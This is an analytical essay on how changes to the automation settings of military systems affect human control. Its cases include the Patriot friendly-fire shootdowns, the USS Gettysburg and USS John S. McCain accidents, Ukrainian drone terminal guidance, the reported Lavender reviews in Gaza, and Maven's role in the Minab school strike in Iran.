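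Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might have made the codes harder to obtain, and that not having them made the accident more likely. It is uncertain whether the codes would have saved the Tornado, because a power failure could have stopped its Mode 1 replies too.

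The missing equipment also left the crew without a full picture of the surrounding airspace. The board considered that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The firing controls worked as usual that night, but the crew lacked much of the information they needed to use them well.

The computer's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were also too broad. They covered the many types in use around the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The board wanted narrower rules based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Such rules would reduce false alarms but could miss a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had. The board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited to fire, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained the crew to fire early and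 trust the system.

According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failure of the Tornado's IFF and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the contributory factors.

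The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile in only one sortie out of 20,000, it would produce about two false targets. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, in which most targets are hostile, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every missile engaged.

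### The order to make the launchers ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any battery fired. Hawley reports that they told units to put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. The computer could still detect and classify targets, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

| Launchers | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
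|---|---|---|
| Standby | No launch | No launch |
| Ready | Launch only if an operator authorises it | Launch unless an operator stops it |

This restriction prevented launches while the launchers stayed on standby, but it also changed the effect of a commander's order to bring them to ready. In automatic mode, with a target already on the screen, that order has the same effect as an order to fire, whereas in semi-automatic mode it only prepares the launchers.

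On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he flew back to his aircraft carrier. In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to the F/A-18.

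The public record confirms only part of this account. Central Command's summary, as quoted in the copied news report, confirms that the command centre ordered a battery to "launch status", that two missiles then launched, and that the soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The quoted passages do not mention standby or automatic mode. The Defense Science Board's unclassified summary also omits the standby restriction, so that detail depends on Hawley.

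Accounts also differ on what the tactical director intended. According to Central Command, the staff believed they had to launch an interceptor quickly. A news story in the AI Incident Database, paraphrasing the summary, reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If so, the staff meant to fire, and confusion about the mode was not the cause. Hawley's version is plausible, because he studied the shootdowns for the Army and spoke to people who investigated them. But the order quoted in the official summary fits either version.

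The two accounts also differ on the false target. The news report on Central Command's findings describes two batteries mistaking the jet for a missile, while Hawley describes a false track that led the interceptor to a jet nearby. Better aircraft identification would help in the first case but might not remove a false track caused by interference.

Even if Hawley is right, the restriction probably did not make a launch more likely than it had been before the Tornado was shot down. Without the restriction, the launchers would have been ready and the system in automatic mode, so the false track would presumably have triggered a launch without any order. The restriction failed because it delayed the automatic launch but did not require anyone to decide separately to fire. Semi-automatic mode would have required an operator to authorise the shot after the launchers were ready, but it would also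 have slowed the response to real ballistic missiles, which is why crews used automatic mode.

The restriction may also have made commanders feel safer than they were. Going to standby seemed to add human control, and it did require someone to give an order, but that person needed to know the mode at every battery to understand what the order would do. Hawley's account is an example of asynchronous evolution because the launch procedure had changed but the tactical director's understanding of it had not.

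### What the Patriot remedies did

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, required the batteries to get specific approval for each engagement, even in self-defence. This directly addressed the danger to friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before approval does. In his view, the decision took Patriot out of combat. No more ballistic missiles needed shooting down during that phase of the war, so nobody learned how many would have got through. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

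The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also warned that future wars would probably involve simultaneous aircraft and missile attacks. During such attacks, more operator control could mean more decisions than a crew has time to make. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who supervise too closely. He also doubts that people can reliably watch an automated system for long periods when nothing happens.

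The Army added another layer of oversight to engagement decisions and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley welcomes the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong, but he notes that training did not become substantially longer. In later tests of Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script.

The British remedies were narrower. The RAF's commander-in-chief recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that every IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. Those steps would help a crew discover a broken transponder but would do nothing about a false track, so they could not have prevented the second accident as Hawley describes it.

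### The Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy has long operated its own highly automated air defence system, Aegis, on cruisers and destroyers. Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Hawley's study, contrasts the two services in his book *Army of None*. He writes that Aegis crews decide in advance how much automation to use against each kind of threat, and can use a physical switch to block every launch until they intend to shoot.

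That switch resembles the standby restriction because both separate the computer's choice of target from the launch. But Aegis crews train with their switch as a normal part of the system, while the Patriot restriction came in the middle of a war, so an Aegis crew is more likely to know what will happen when they release the switch.

Aegis ships have still hit friendly and civilian aircraft. In 1988, an Aegis cruiser destroyed an airliner, one of the cases Bode studied. On 22 December 2024, another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived.

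U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the cruiser USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 to too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier's group, a lack of forceful correction among the cruiser's crew, and poor cohesion across the group. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its IFF system and the data link that shared aircraft positions had repeatedly failed, and the crew on duty did not know IFF was not working.

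The Navy also changed its plan late, reassigning some of its strike aircraft to defend the ships after Houthi forces in Yemen responded sooner than expected to American strikes. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the change surprised the cruiser's captain, who questioned it. Some messages from returning aircraft went unanswered, and observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew then classified the two approaching jets as unknown. The officer overseeing the battle ordered a halt almost five minutes after the first report of firing.

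Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. A person chose to fire, so this accident differs from an automatic launch after a misunderstood order. It also shows the limits of the Aegis approach, since a crew with full control of the firing decision can still lack the information to make it well. Nothing published suggests that anyone had altered the firing controls.

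Afterwards, the Navy found that the IFF software problem affected many ships. It spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Software corrections can themselves require crews to relearn what they can trust.

### The collision of USS John S. McCain

The clearest case of control moving to the wrong place is a ship collision that involved no AI or weapons. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when the destroyer's crew thought they had lost steering. The destroyer turned left into the tanker's path, and the collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

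The destroyer had touch-screen stations from which sailors could control steering and thrust, the power that drives the ship forward. Just before the accident, the captain saw that one sailor was struggling to handle both, so he ordered the crew to move thrust to a neighbouring station. Professional Mariner reported that the crew member making the transfer moved steering as well, by mistake. The first sailor could no longer steer and concluded that the steering had failed, when it was working under someone else's control.

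While trying to slow down, the crew then mixed up the throttle controls and ran the ship's two propeller shafts at different speeds, which turned the ship towards the tanker, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*. The captain's order had changed who held each control, and the people on the bridge no longer knew who held which one.

The ship was also using a backup manual mode. In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the NTSB listed this among the contributing factors because it allowed an "unintentional, unilateral transfer of steering control". One station could take over steering without confirmation from the other. Requiring both to confirm would have made an accidental transfer harder, but it could also delay a transfer the crew needed in an emergency.

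The NTSB identified the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and inadequate bridge procedures. It also criticised the crew for not following the emergency procedure for lost steering, including its requirement to warn nearby ships. Singapore's investigators also found that the crew did not understand how the transfer of control worked, according to Naval Today's *‘Sudden turn’ of USS John S McCain caused fatal collision*.

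Training was only part of the explanation. Task & Purpose quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the touch-screen design made the operators' errors more likely. A physical throttle lets a sailor feel its position and makes it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed. The touch screen removed that cue, much as automatic loading in Olson's example removed the awareness pilots got from typing in an altitude.

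In 2019, the Navy decided to return its destroyers to physical throttles and traditional helm controls. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reported that sailors overwhelmingly preferred these controls. The Navy planned the first installation for summer 2020, once training was in place and engineers had fully tested the new hardware and software.

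That condition was sensible because going back to an older control is still an alteration. During the work, some destroyers would have touch screens and others physical throttles, so a sailor who moved between ships could bring the wrong habits along. The new throttles also addressed only part of the accident, because they could make unequal thrust easier to notice but could not by themselves correct weak oversight or teach a crew what to do when steering seemed to fail.

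The collision is relevant to military AI because the crew's mistake did not depend on how the steering computer worked. If the drone unit let two operators pass aircraft between their screens, one might press abort after control had moved to the other, see no response, and blame the radio link. The operators would have lost track of who was in control, however simple or advanced the aircraft's software was.

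### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

Procedures can also diverge without any new equipment. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. Both services were part of the same operation but had come to follow different procedures.

The Black Hawk helicopters used an IFF code meant for flights outside the no-fly zone, so they did not give the reply the fighters expected inside it. They also stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. The crew of an Air Force radar aircraft had been in contact with the Black Hawks but did not stop the attack. Air Force investigators found a chain of errors that included the pilots' misidentification, failures by the radar aircraft's crew and poor integration of the helicopters into the wider operation.

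Scott Snook, an Army officer who analysed the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000), called the process "practical drift", the gradual movement of everyday practice away from written rules. Each unit's habits worked well enough when it flew alone but became dangerous when the units met. This kind of alteration is hard to assess because no one made a single decision to change the controls. A review of the written procedures would have found a common system that the units no longer used.

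### The Navy's drone boats

Reports of accidents with newer autonomous vessels are much less complete. In August 2025, Reuters reported that a drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a US Navy support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. In a separate test off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it. Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the events. One of them attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

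In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported on another Navy test that year, in which more than a dozen drone boats stopped accepting commands. A fail-safe then left them idling in the water. Stopping may be the safest response when nothing is near the boat, but an idle boat can block other vessels, including those that come to recover it.

These accounts are press reports rather than the findings of a public inquiry, and neither identifies an alteration that caused the failures. They suggest a possible weakness in systems built from several suppliers' parts. One company may test the engine controls and another the navigation software, while nobody tests what happens if communication between the two systems fails during a tow. Without the test records, it is unclear whether that happened here.

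### What accidents leave out

Investigators know how an event ended, which can make earlier warnings look clearer than they were. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley regards this as hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

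Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence in 1992, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. The early warning counts against the idea that he found the problem only in hindsight. However, the paper was a general warning about automation and could not have predicted the standby order, which commanders improvised 11 years later.

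Secrecy makes it hard to check the investigators' reasoning. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18, and the summary does not explain why the batteries misidentified the aircraft. The Navy released a 152-page investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown but removed many of the conclusions, according to Marine Corps Times. The withheld material could help show whether the Navy's remedies are adequate.

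The cases are also very few and unrepresentative. Armed forces are more likely to hold a detailed inquiry when they kill their own people or lose an expensive aircraft than when an operator approves a doubtful strike on an enemy vehicle. Most of the available cases therefore involve friendly fire or collisions. They provide much less evidence about mistaken attacks on civilians, and almost none about targets that a force missed because it had added too many controls.

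Even a full set of accident reports would not be enough to measure how risky alterations are, because it would leave out the alterations that caused no harm. If a unit changed settings in 30 weeks of the year, about 58% of its accidents would happen in those weeks even if the changes had no effect. To measure the effect, analysts would have to compare accident rates in weeks with and without changes and account for why the unit made the changes, since it may change more settings when the fighting is worse.

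No count exists of how often commanders moved Patriot launchers from standby to ready between the Tornado shootdown and the loss of the F/A-18. They may have done so many times without a wrong launch, or only once.

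## What has been observed in recent wars

Patriot is also one of 28 air defence systems covered in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a broader study of how upgrades have changed the operator's job since the 1970s. Bode and Watts argue that operators still formally have control, but that decades of added automation have left them with much less actual control. Reports from more recent wars describe similar changes in drones and in the software that helps staff choose targets. None comes with published logs of what a system did and who approved it, so how far to trust them depends on whether the source is an official, a participant, a manufacturer or someone studying footage.

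### Six seconds to object

Bode and Watts catalogued systems that at least 60 states have used. Eleven are close-in weapons, which defend a ship or base at ranges of around 15 kilometres. Another eleven defend wider areas, and six intercept ballistic missiles. For each system, the catalogue lists upgrades and automated tasks. Where figures were available, it also lists how long the system takes to engage a target after detecting it in automatic mode, and how many targets it can handle at once. Bode and Watts then studied the Patriot shootdowns and three incidents in which an American Aegis cruiser, a Buk missile over Ukraine and a Tor-M1 missile over Tehran each destroyed an airliner.

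Automation mostly arrived in modest steps, so no force had to decide to remove its operators. Many close-in weapons, including the Crotale and the Goalkeeper, now reportedly take about six seconds from detection to engagement. Russia's longer-range S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. People involved in designing India's ballistic missile defence said it may need a person only to abort an interception.

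Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack. The operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. The operator should also be able to abort the attack. Six seconds is probably too short to question a choice properly.

The six-second figure is for automatic mode, though, so it limits the time to veto a shot more than the time to approve one. A missile flying at the speed of sound takes about 44 seconds to cover 15 kilometres. If the system needs six of those seconds, an operator in manual mode could in principle have more than half a minute to approve a shot at a single missile. Faster missiles, later detection or several missiles at once would leave much less time.

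Some upgrades also help the operator. The French company Thales says that an infrared camera added to the Crotale lets operators tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which they can't do with radar. This manufacturer's claim is plausible, and it suggests that the same upgrade can provide both automation and better information.

A common reply is that these systems work under narrow, well-tested conditions. Bode and Watts quote a version of it from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign wrote in 2020 that Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun seemed to be within the bounds of meaningful human control because they operate within tight parameters in relatively controlled environments, target munitions rather than people, and allow a human override. An article in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that at superhuman speeds,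 as in ship self-defence, a system can work better without a human in the loop.

The reply is convincing for a gun that protects a ship at sea from incoming missiles, since few harmless objects there behave like missiles. It is weaker for systems that share the sky with airliners and friendly jets. Even when tight parameters restrict what the software treats as a threat, a harmless aircraft can fly into range and match them, as a descending Tornado jet did when it fitted Patriot's rules for an anti-radiation missile.

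The catalogue lists what systems can do but not how crews use them, so it can't settle the dispute. Its sources are manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries, think tanks and the press. Bode and Watts warn that companies may exaggerate or play down automation, that failed tests seldom become public, and that crews may never use a system's automatic mode. In 2014, for example, a British minister told Parliament that a person had to authorise every release of weapons by Phalanx. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, describes an automatic mode in which Phalanx can engage missiles without immediate human supervision. Both statements could be true if British crews did not use that mode.

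The shootdowns provide more detail, but Bode and Watts chose them because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Not all of them involved a machine acting alone. The captain of the American cruiser authorised the missiles that destroyed the airliner in 1988, so that case is mainly about what the crew believed they were shooting at.

### How jamming moved the last seconds of an attack

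In Ukraine, jamming has led forces to automate much smaller and cheaper weapons. The operator of a small attack drone steers by live video sent over a radio link. That link is often worst just before impact, because the drone is flying low, behind trees or buildings, and close to any jammer protecting the target. If the video cuts out in the last few seconds, the drone will probably miss.

On-board guidance for the last phase avoids this. A typical attack has four steps:

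1. The operator flies the drone to the area and finds a target on the video.
2. The operator marks the target, and the drone's software records what it looks like.
3. The software keeps the target in view and steers towards it.
4. If the link fails, the drone carries on to impact.

A person still chooses the target but can no longer correct the drone in the last seconds of an attack. The drone unit's commander accepted the same loss of control so that the aircraft could continue approved attacks under jamming. Some drones instead avoid radio jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands.

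Another alteration lets the drone find its own target after it loses its link to the operator. The operator may choose an area and a type of target, but never sees the vehicle the drone attacks. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to do this when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. The claim is one sentence in a news summary, with no named drone or count of attacks. The similar claim about Russia's V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in how the weapon is portrayed.

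The two arrangements leave different ways to stop an attack:

| | Following a target that a person chose | Choosing a target after the link is lost |
|---|---|---|
| What the person decided | To attack this particular vehicle | To allow attacks in an area, perhaps on one type of target |
| While the link works | The operator can abort, if the drone still accepts commands after the target is marked | The operator can recall the drone, but has no specific target to judge |
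| After the link fails | No abort by radio | No abort by radio |
| What can still stop the attack | Preset rules, such as breaking off if the software loses sight of the target | Preset limits on area, time and target type |
| Likely mistake | The software switches to a nearby object, or a bus stops beside the target | The software takes a civilian vehicle for a military one |

The time without control also differs. A drone that follows a marked target may need only seconds to reach it, so there is little time for the scene to change. A drone that searches for a target may fly for several minutes, and its operator can't call it off if friendly troops move into the area.

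Public figures on how well such drones work are scarce. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). His remark is more credible because a manufacturer has little reason to understate what such technology can do. But he described no test, and his figure concerns targets the software misses, not how often a drone would attack the wrong thing.

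Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the newspaper said it leaves the final decision to strike to a person. That could be true of a drone whose operator steers it to impact or of one that follows a marked target without a link. The companies were also describing their products as intended, and a unit at the front may change the settings. Bode notes that most makers of loitering munitions present them as having a human in or on the loop, though many also hint that the weapons could attack without one. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* likewise describes human approval as the usual practice, with an apparent potential to strike without it.

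### Twenty seconds for a target in Gaza

An approval step can also lose its value while remaining in place. Decision-support systems gather intelligence and propose targets for staff to accept or reject, but don't fire weapons themselves. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) examines press reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call about three such systems that Israel allegedly used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023: Habsora (also called the Gospel), Lavender and Where's Daddy.

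According to unnamed members of the army's targeting staff, automation raised production from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, about 730 times as many. People still had to check the proposals, and this became the slowest step. One source compared the work to a factory, said there was no time to examine a target in depth, and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender and spent about 20 seconds on each person it marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

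A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each proposal can review 180 an hour, compared with six at ten minutes each. Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases, so around 18 of those 180 people would have only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. A reviewer who checks only that the target is male would not detect that a man has no such connection.

Consent did better than veto in the drone unit only because some proposals expired before anyone reviewed them, so the advantage disappears if staff review every proposal. If staff also catch almost no errors, nearly all of the 10 wrong targets in every 100 go ahead under either setting, even though a person has approved each one.

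The Israeli army disputed the reports about Lavender when they appeared in April 2024. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and check it against international law and the army's own rules.

The army's reply and the anonymous sources' accounts of what happened could both be accurate. The reply mainly describes what the army's directives require, and a rule requiring an independent examination doesn't guarantee enough time for one. Interviews with participants are one of the few ways to learn about pressure from superiors, which footage wouldn't show. But interviews with a few people can't establish how common 20-second reviews were across the army or over the whole war. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice breached the duty to take precautions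 in attack, but their conclusion depends on the accuracy of this reporting.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

The American counterpart, Project Maven, has a better-documented history. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to bring AI into military work, and Google left it in 2018 after employees objected. The data company Palantir took over and developed the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one display. It can also classify targets, recommend weapons and prepare strike plans. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by the Washington think tank CSIS, much of what the public knows about the system comes from government and company demonstrations, interviews and reporting on the Iran war. Demonstrations show what the system can do, but not how carefully tired staff check its results.

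The US military first publicly linked Maven to individual strikes in February 2024, according to the monitoring group Airwars. American forces had attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped identify possible threats. She did not say how staff had checked the results.

Two years later, Maven supported a far larger operation. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Planners could have prepared many of the targets long before, so this rate doesn't measure how quickly they were reviewed. According to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated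 courses of action for it. In a clip broadcast by Democracy Now!, Palantir's technology chief expected people to look back on the campaign as the first large combat operation of its kind.

Accounts differ on what the language model Claude did inside Maven. Military Times reported that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder wrote that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets. Defense One (2026) stressed that the model is one component of a larger system. The evidence therefore does not fully support headlines that credit or blame Claude for particular strikes.

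Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The data predate the version used in Iran. They cover only how well the software recognises objects in images, so they don't measure the quality of targets after staff have combined several sources, or show whether a correctly identified building is a barracks or a school.

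### The school in Minab

On the morning of that first day, a missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Some earlier counts were as high as 175.

Evidence from the scene identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk missile. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of one striking next to the school, and Iranian state media showed fragments. ProPublica noted that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. An unnamed American official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. But Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after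 the strike.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the two were walled off from each other sometime between 2013 and 2016. American databases continued to list the site as military. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, an intelligence analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, gives a similar account.

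This is asynchronous evolution on a large scale, because the site changed but the record that every later step depended on was not updated. The outdated record could have led to a strike even without AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes former military officials who blame people for feeding outdated information into Maven. They say analysts can compare old and new satellite images for changes, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that here. Without such a comparison, reviewers with the old record would have had little reason to doubt the target.

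Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also said that the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that the Pentagon had cut civilian protection staff. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

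If the officials are right, staff relied on Maven for a safety check that its maker says it was never meant to provide. This mistake is easy to make when a new system replaces several older steps. An analyst who opened each source separately might have noticed the date on an image, but one who sees them all in a single display may assume that the system has already compared the dates. Staff cuts and a shorter schedule would also have left fewer chances to discover that it had not.

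The claims about the strike have very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Main evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| An American Tomahawk hit the site | Authenticated video, missile fragments and unnamed officials | Firmly |
| The targeting database wrongly listed the site as military | Unnamed officials, consistent with satellite images | Well, though the inquiry is unpublished |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Officials involved in the inquiry, through Bloomberg | Reported, but nobody outside can check it |
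| Maven's software did not malfunction | Palantir's statement | Unverified claim by an interested party |
| AI chose the school without a human decision | None of the available reporting | Not established |
| Someone checked current images before approving the strike | No public evidence either way | Unknown |

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans make the final decisions on what to strike and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), which quoted him, also said that Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the school as a target. This second-hand account is weak evidence. Even if it is correct, the software may only have passed on a site that people had classified as military years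 earlier, and a person may have approved it because of that classification.

Adding another reviewer would have helped only if that person had better information. If the software and the reviewer both depend on the same wrong database, the reviewer's agreement doesn't show that the software is right. Someone who compared recent images or searched for the school's public website would have had a real chance of finding the error.

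Since the strike, Palantir has built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a source cited by Bloomberg. The tools could catch a similar mistake, but they could also give staff a better reason than before to leave the search for outdated intelligence to the software.

### The case for controlling the advice

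Amoroso and colleagues argue that the standard of meaningful human control should cover decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. They say the person who makes the final decision is there partly to catch errors that the software can't. Someone without the time, information or freedom to disagree can't do that, so human approval of every strike may provide only the appearance of control.

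Time pressure can come from the situation or be created by superiors. In nuclear early warning it comes from the situation, because a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Faster detection by AI might not give leaders more time to decide, as its supporters hope, because officers would have to verify the warning. Even a highly accurate system could produce a rare false alarm, and its reasoning may be hard to follow. If the software saved four minutes but verification took five minutes longer than before, leaders would have one minute less.

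In Gaza, according to the sources, the pressure came from commanders who wanted more targets. Bloomberg gives a similar account of the Iran campaign, in which an order for a massive first assault shortened the reviews. Commanders can reduce this pressure by asking for fewer targets or postponing some strikes, whereas they can't slow an incoming missile. The argument that people are too slow for ship defence therefore gives little reason to hurry the review of the Minab school, which had been standing for years. Postponing strikes does have military disadvantages, because mobile targets may move and the enemy may recover from the surprise.

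Amoroso and colleagues also explain why reviewers may accept bad advice even when they have doubts. Reviewers are given a ready-made list of targets but have to make an effort to find evidence against any of them. The recommendation also anchors their later judgements. Finally, reviewers may suffer personally if they wrongly override the system, but can blame the AI if they accept a bad recommendation.

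Their proposed standard is that decision-makers must be able to assess whether the system's reading of the situation is true, form a considered judgement about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter out bad advice. By that standard, the reviewers at Minab probably lacked control, however long they had, if they could not access the 2019 observations. In September 2026, witnesses at a congressional hearing said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

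The standard is demanding but imprecise. It sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a force could claim to meet it without changing much. It is also very broad, because it covers the maps, databases and summaries that staff have always relied on. Minab is a good argument for that breadth. The most damaging error there was in an ordinary database, which suggests that a rule limited to AI would miss part of the problem.

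### Settings that outsiders cannot see

Footage can show which weapon hit a building and roughly when, but not which control settings were in force. If a drone's video breaks up three seconds before impact, the recording could look the same whether the operator was steering until the signal failed, the drone was following a marked vehicle, or it was searching for a target by itself. Wreckage may reveal a processor able to recognise vehicles, but not whether the crew had switched that function on. The dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya remains unresolved for the same reason.

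People with direct knowledge have reasons to say little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Central Command declined to discuss whether AI had a role at Minab because of the pending investigation. Officials later said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest, but had not made a final decision. A Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was continuing.

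System logs could reveal much of what is still unknown. For a drone strike, they could show the active mode, the state of the radio link and when the operator last had a working abort command. For a strike planned with Maven, they could show what was on the display, how old the intelligence was, which images the reviewer opened and how long the review lasted. They would be less useful for explaining why a reviewer agreed, which might depend on a superior's instructions or fear of blame.

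Outsiders also can't put a single strike in context because they lack totals, such as how many proposed targets reviewers rejected. If reviewers rejected 30% of proposals during a campaign, their review probably had some effect. A rate close to zero would suggest either that the proposals were excellent or that reviewers checked very little. To tell which, an analyst would need to know how many approved targets were wrong, and armed forces may not know that themselves. Rules of engagement make human control harder still to judge from outside because, as Bode and Watts point out, they change with the situation and are often secret. A crew may be allowed to use an automatic mode one day and forbidden to use it the next, with no visible change to the weapon.

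## When a change must be tested and reviewed again, and who decides

Armed forces have their own rules on which changes to a weapon need a new test or a new approval. In the United States, the main rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has two separate procedures. Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons and must review them again after some modifications. Testers check any change made after a weapon's first operational test, whether or not senior officials review it.

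### Which changes go to senior officials

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review if they have no mode intended to work autonomously. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as their targets are objects and not people. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit that second exemption. The speed of incoming missiles is a good reason for it, but because the exemption depends on what a weapon is meant to hit, it doesn't account for errors like the one that killed the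 Tornado's crew, when the computer mistook their jet for a missile.

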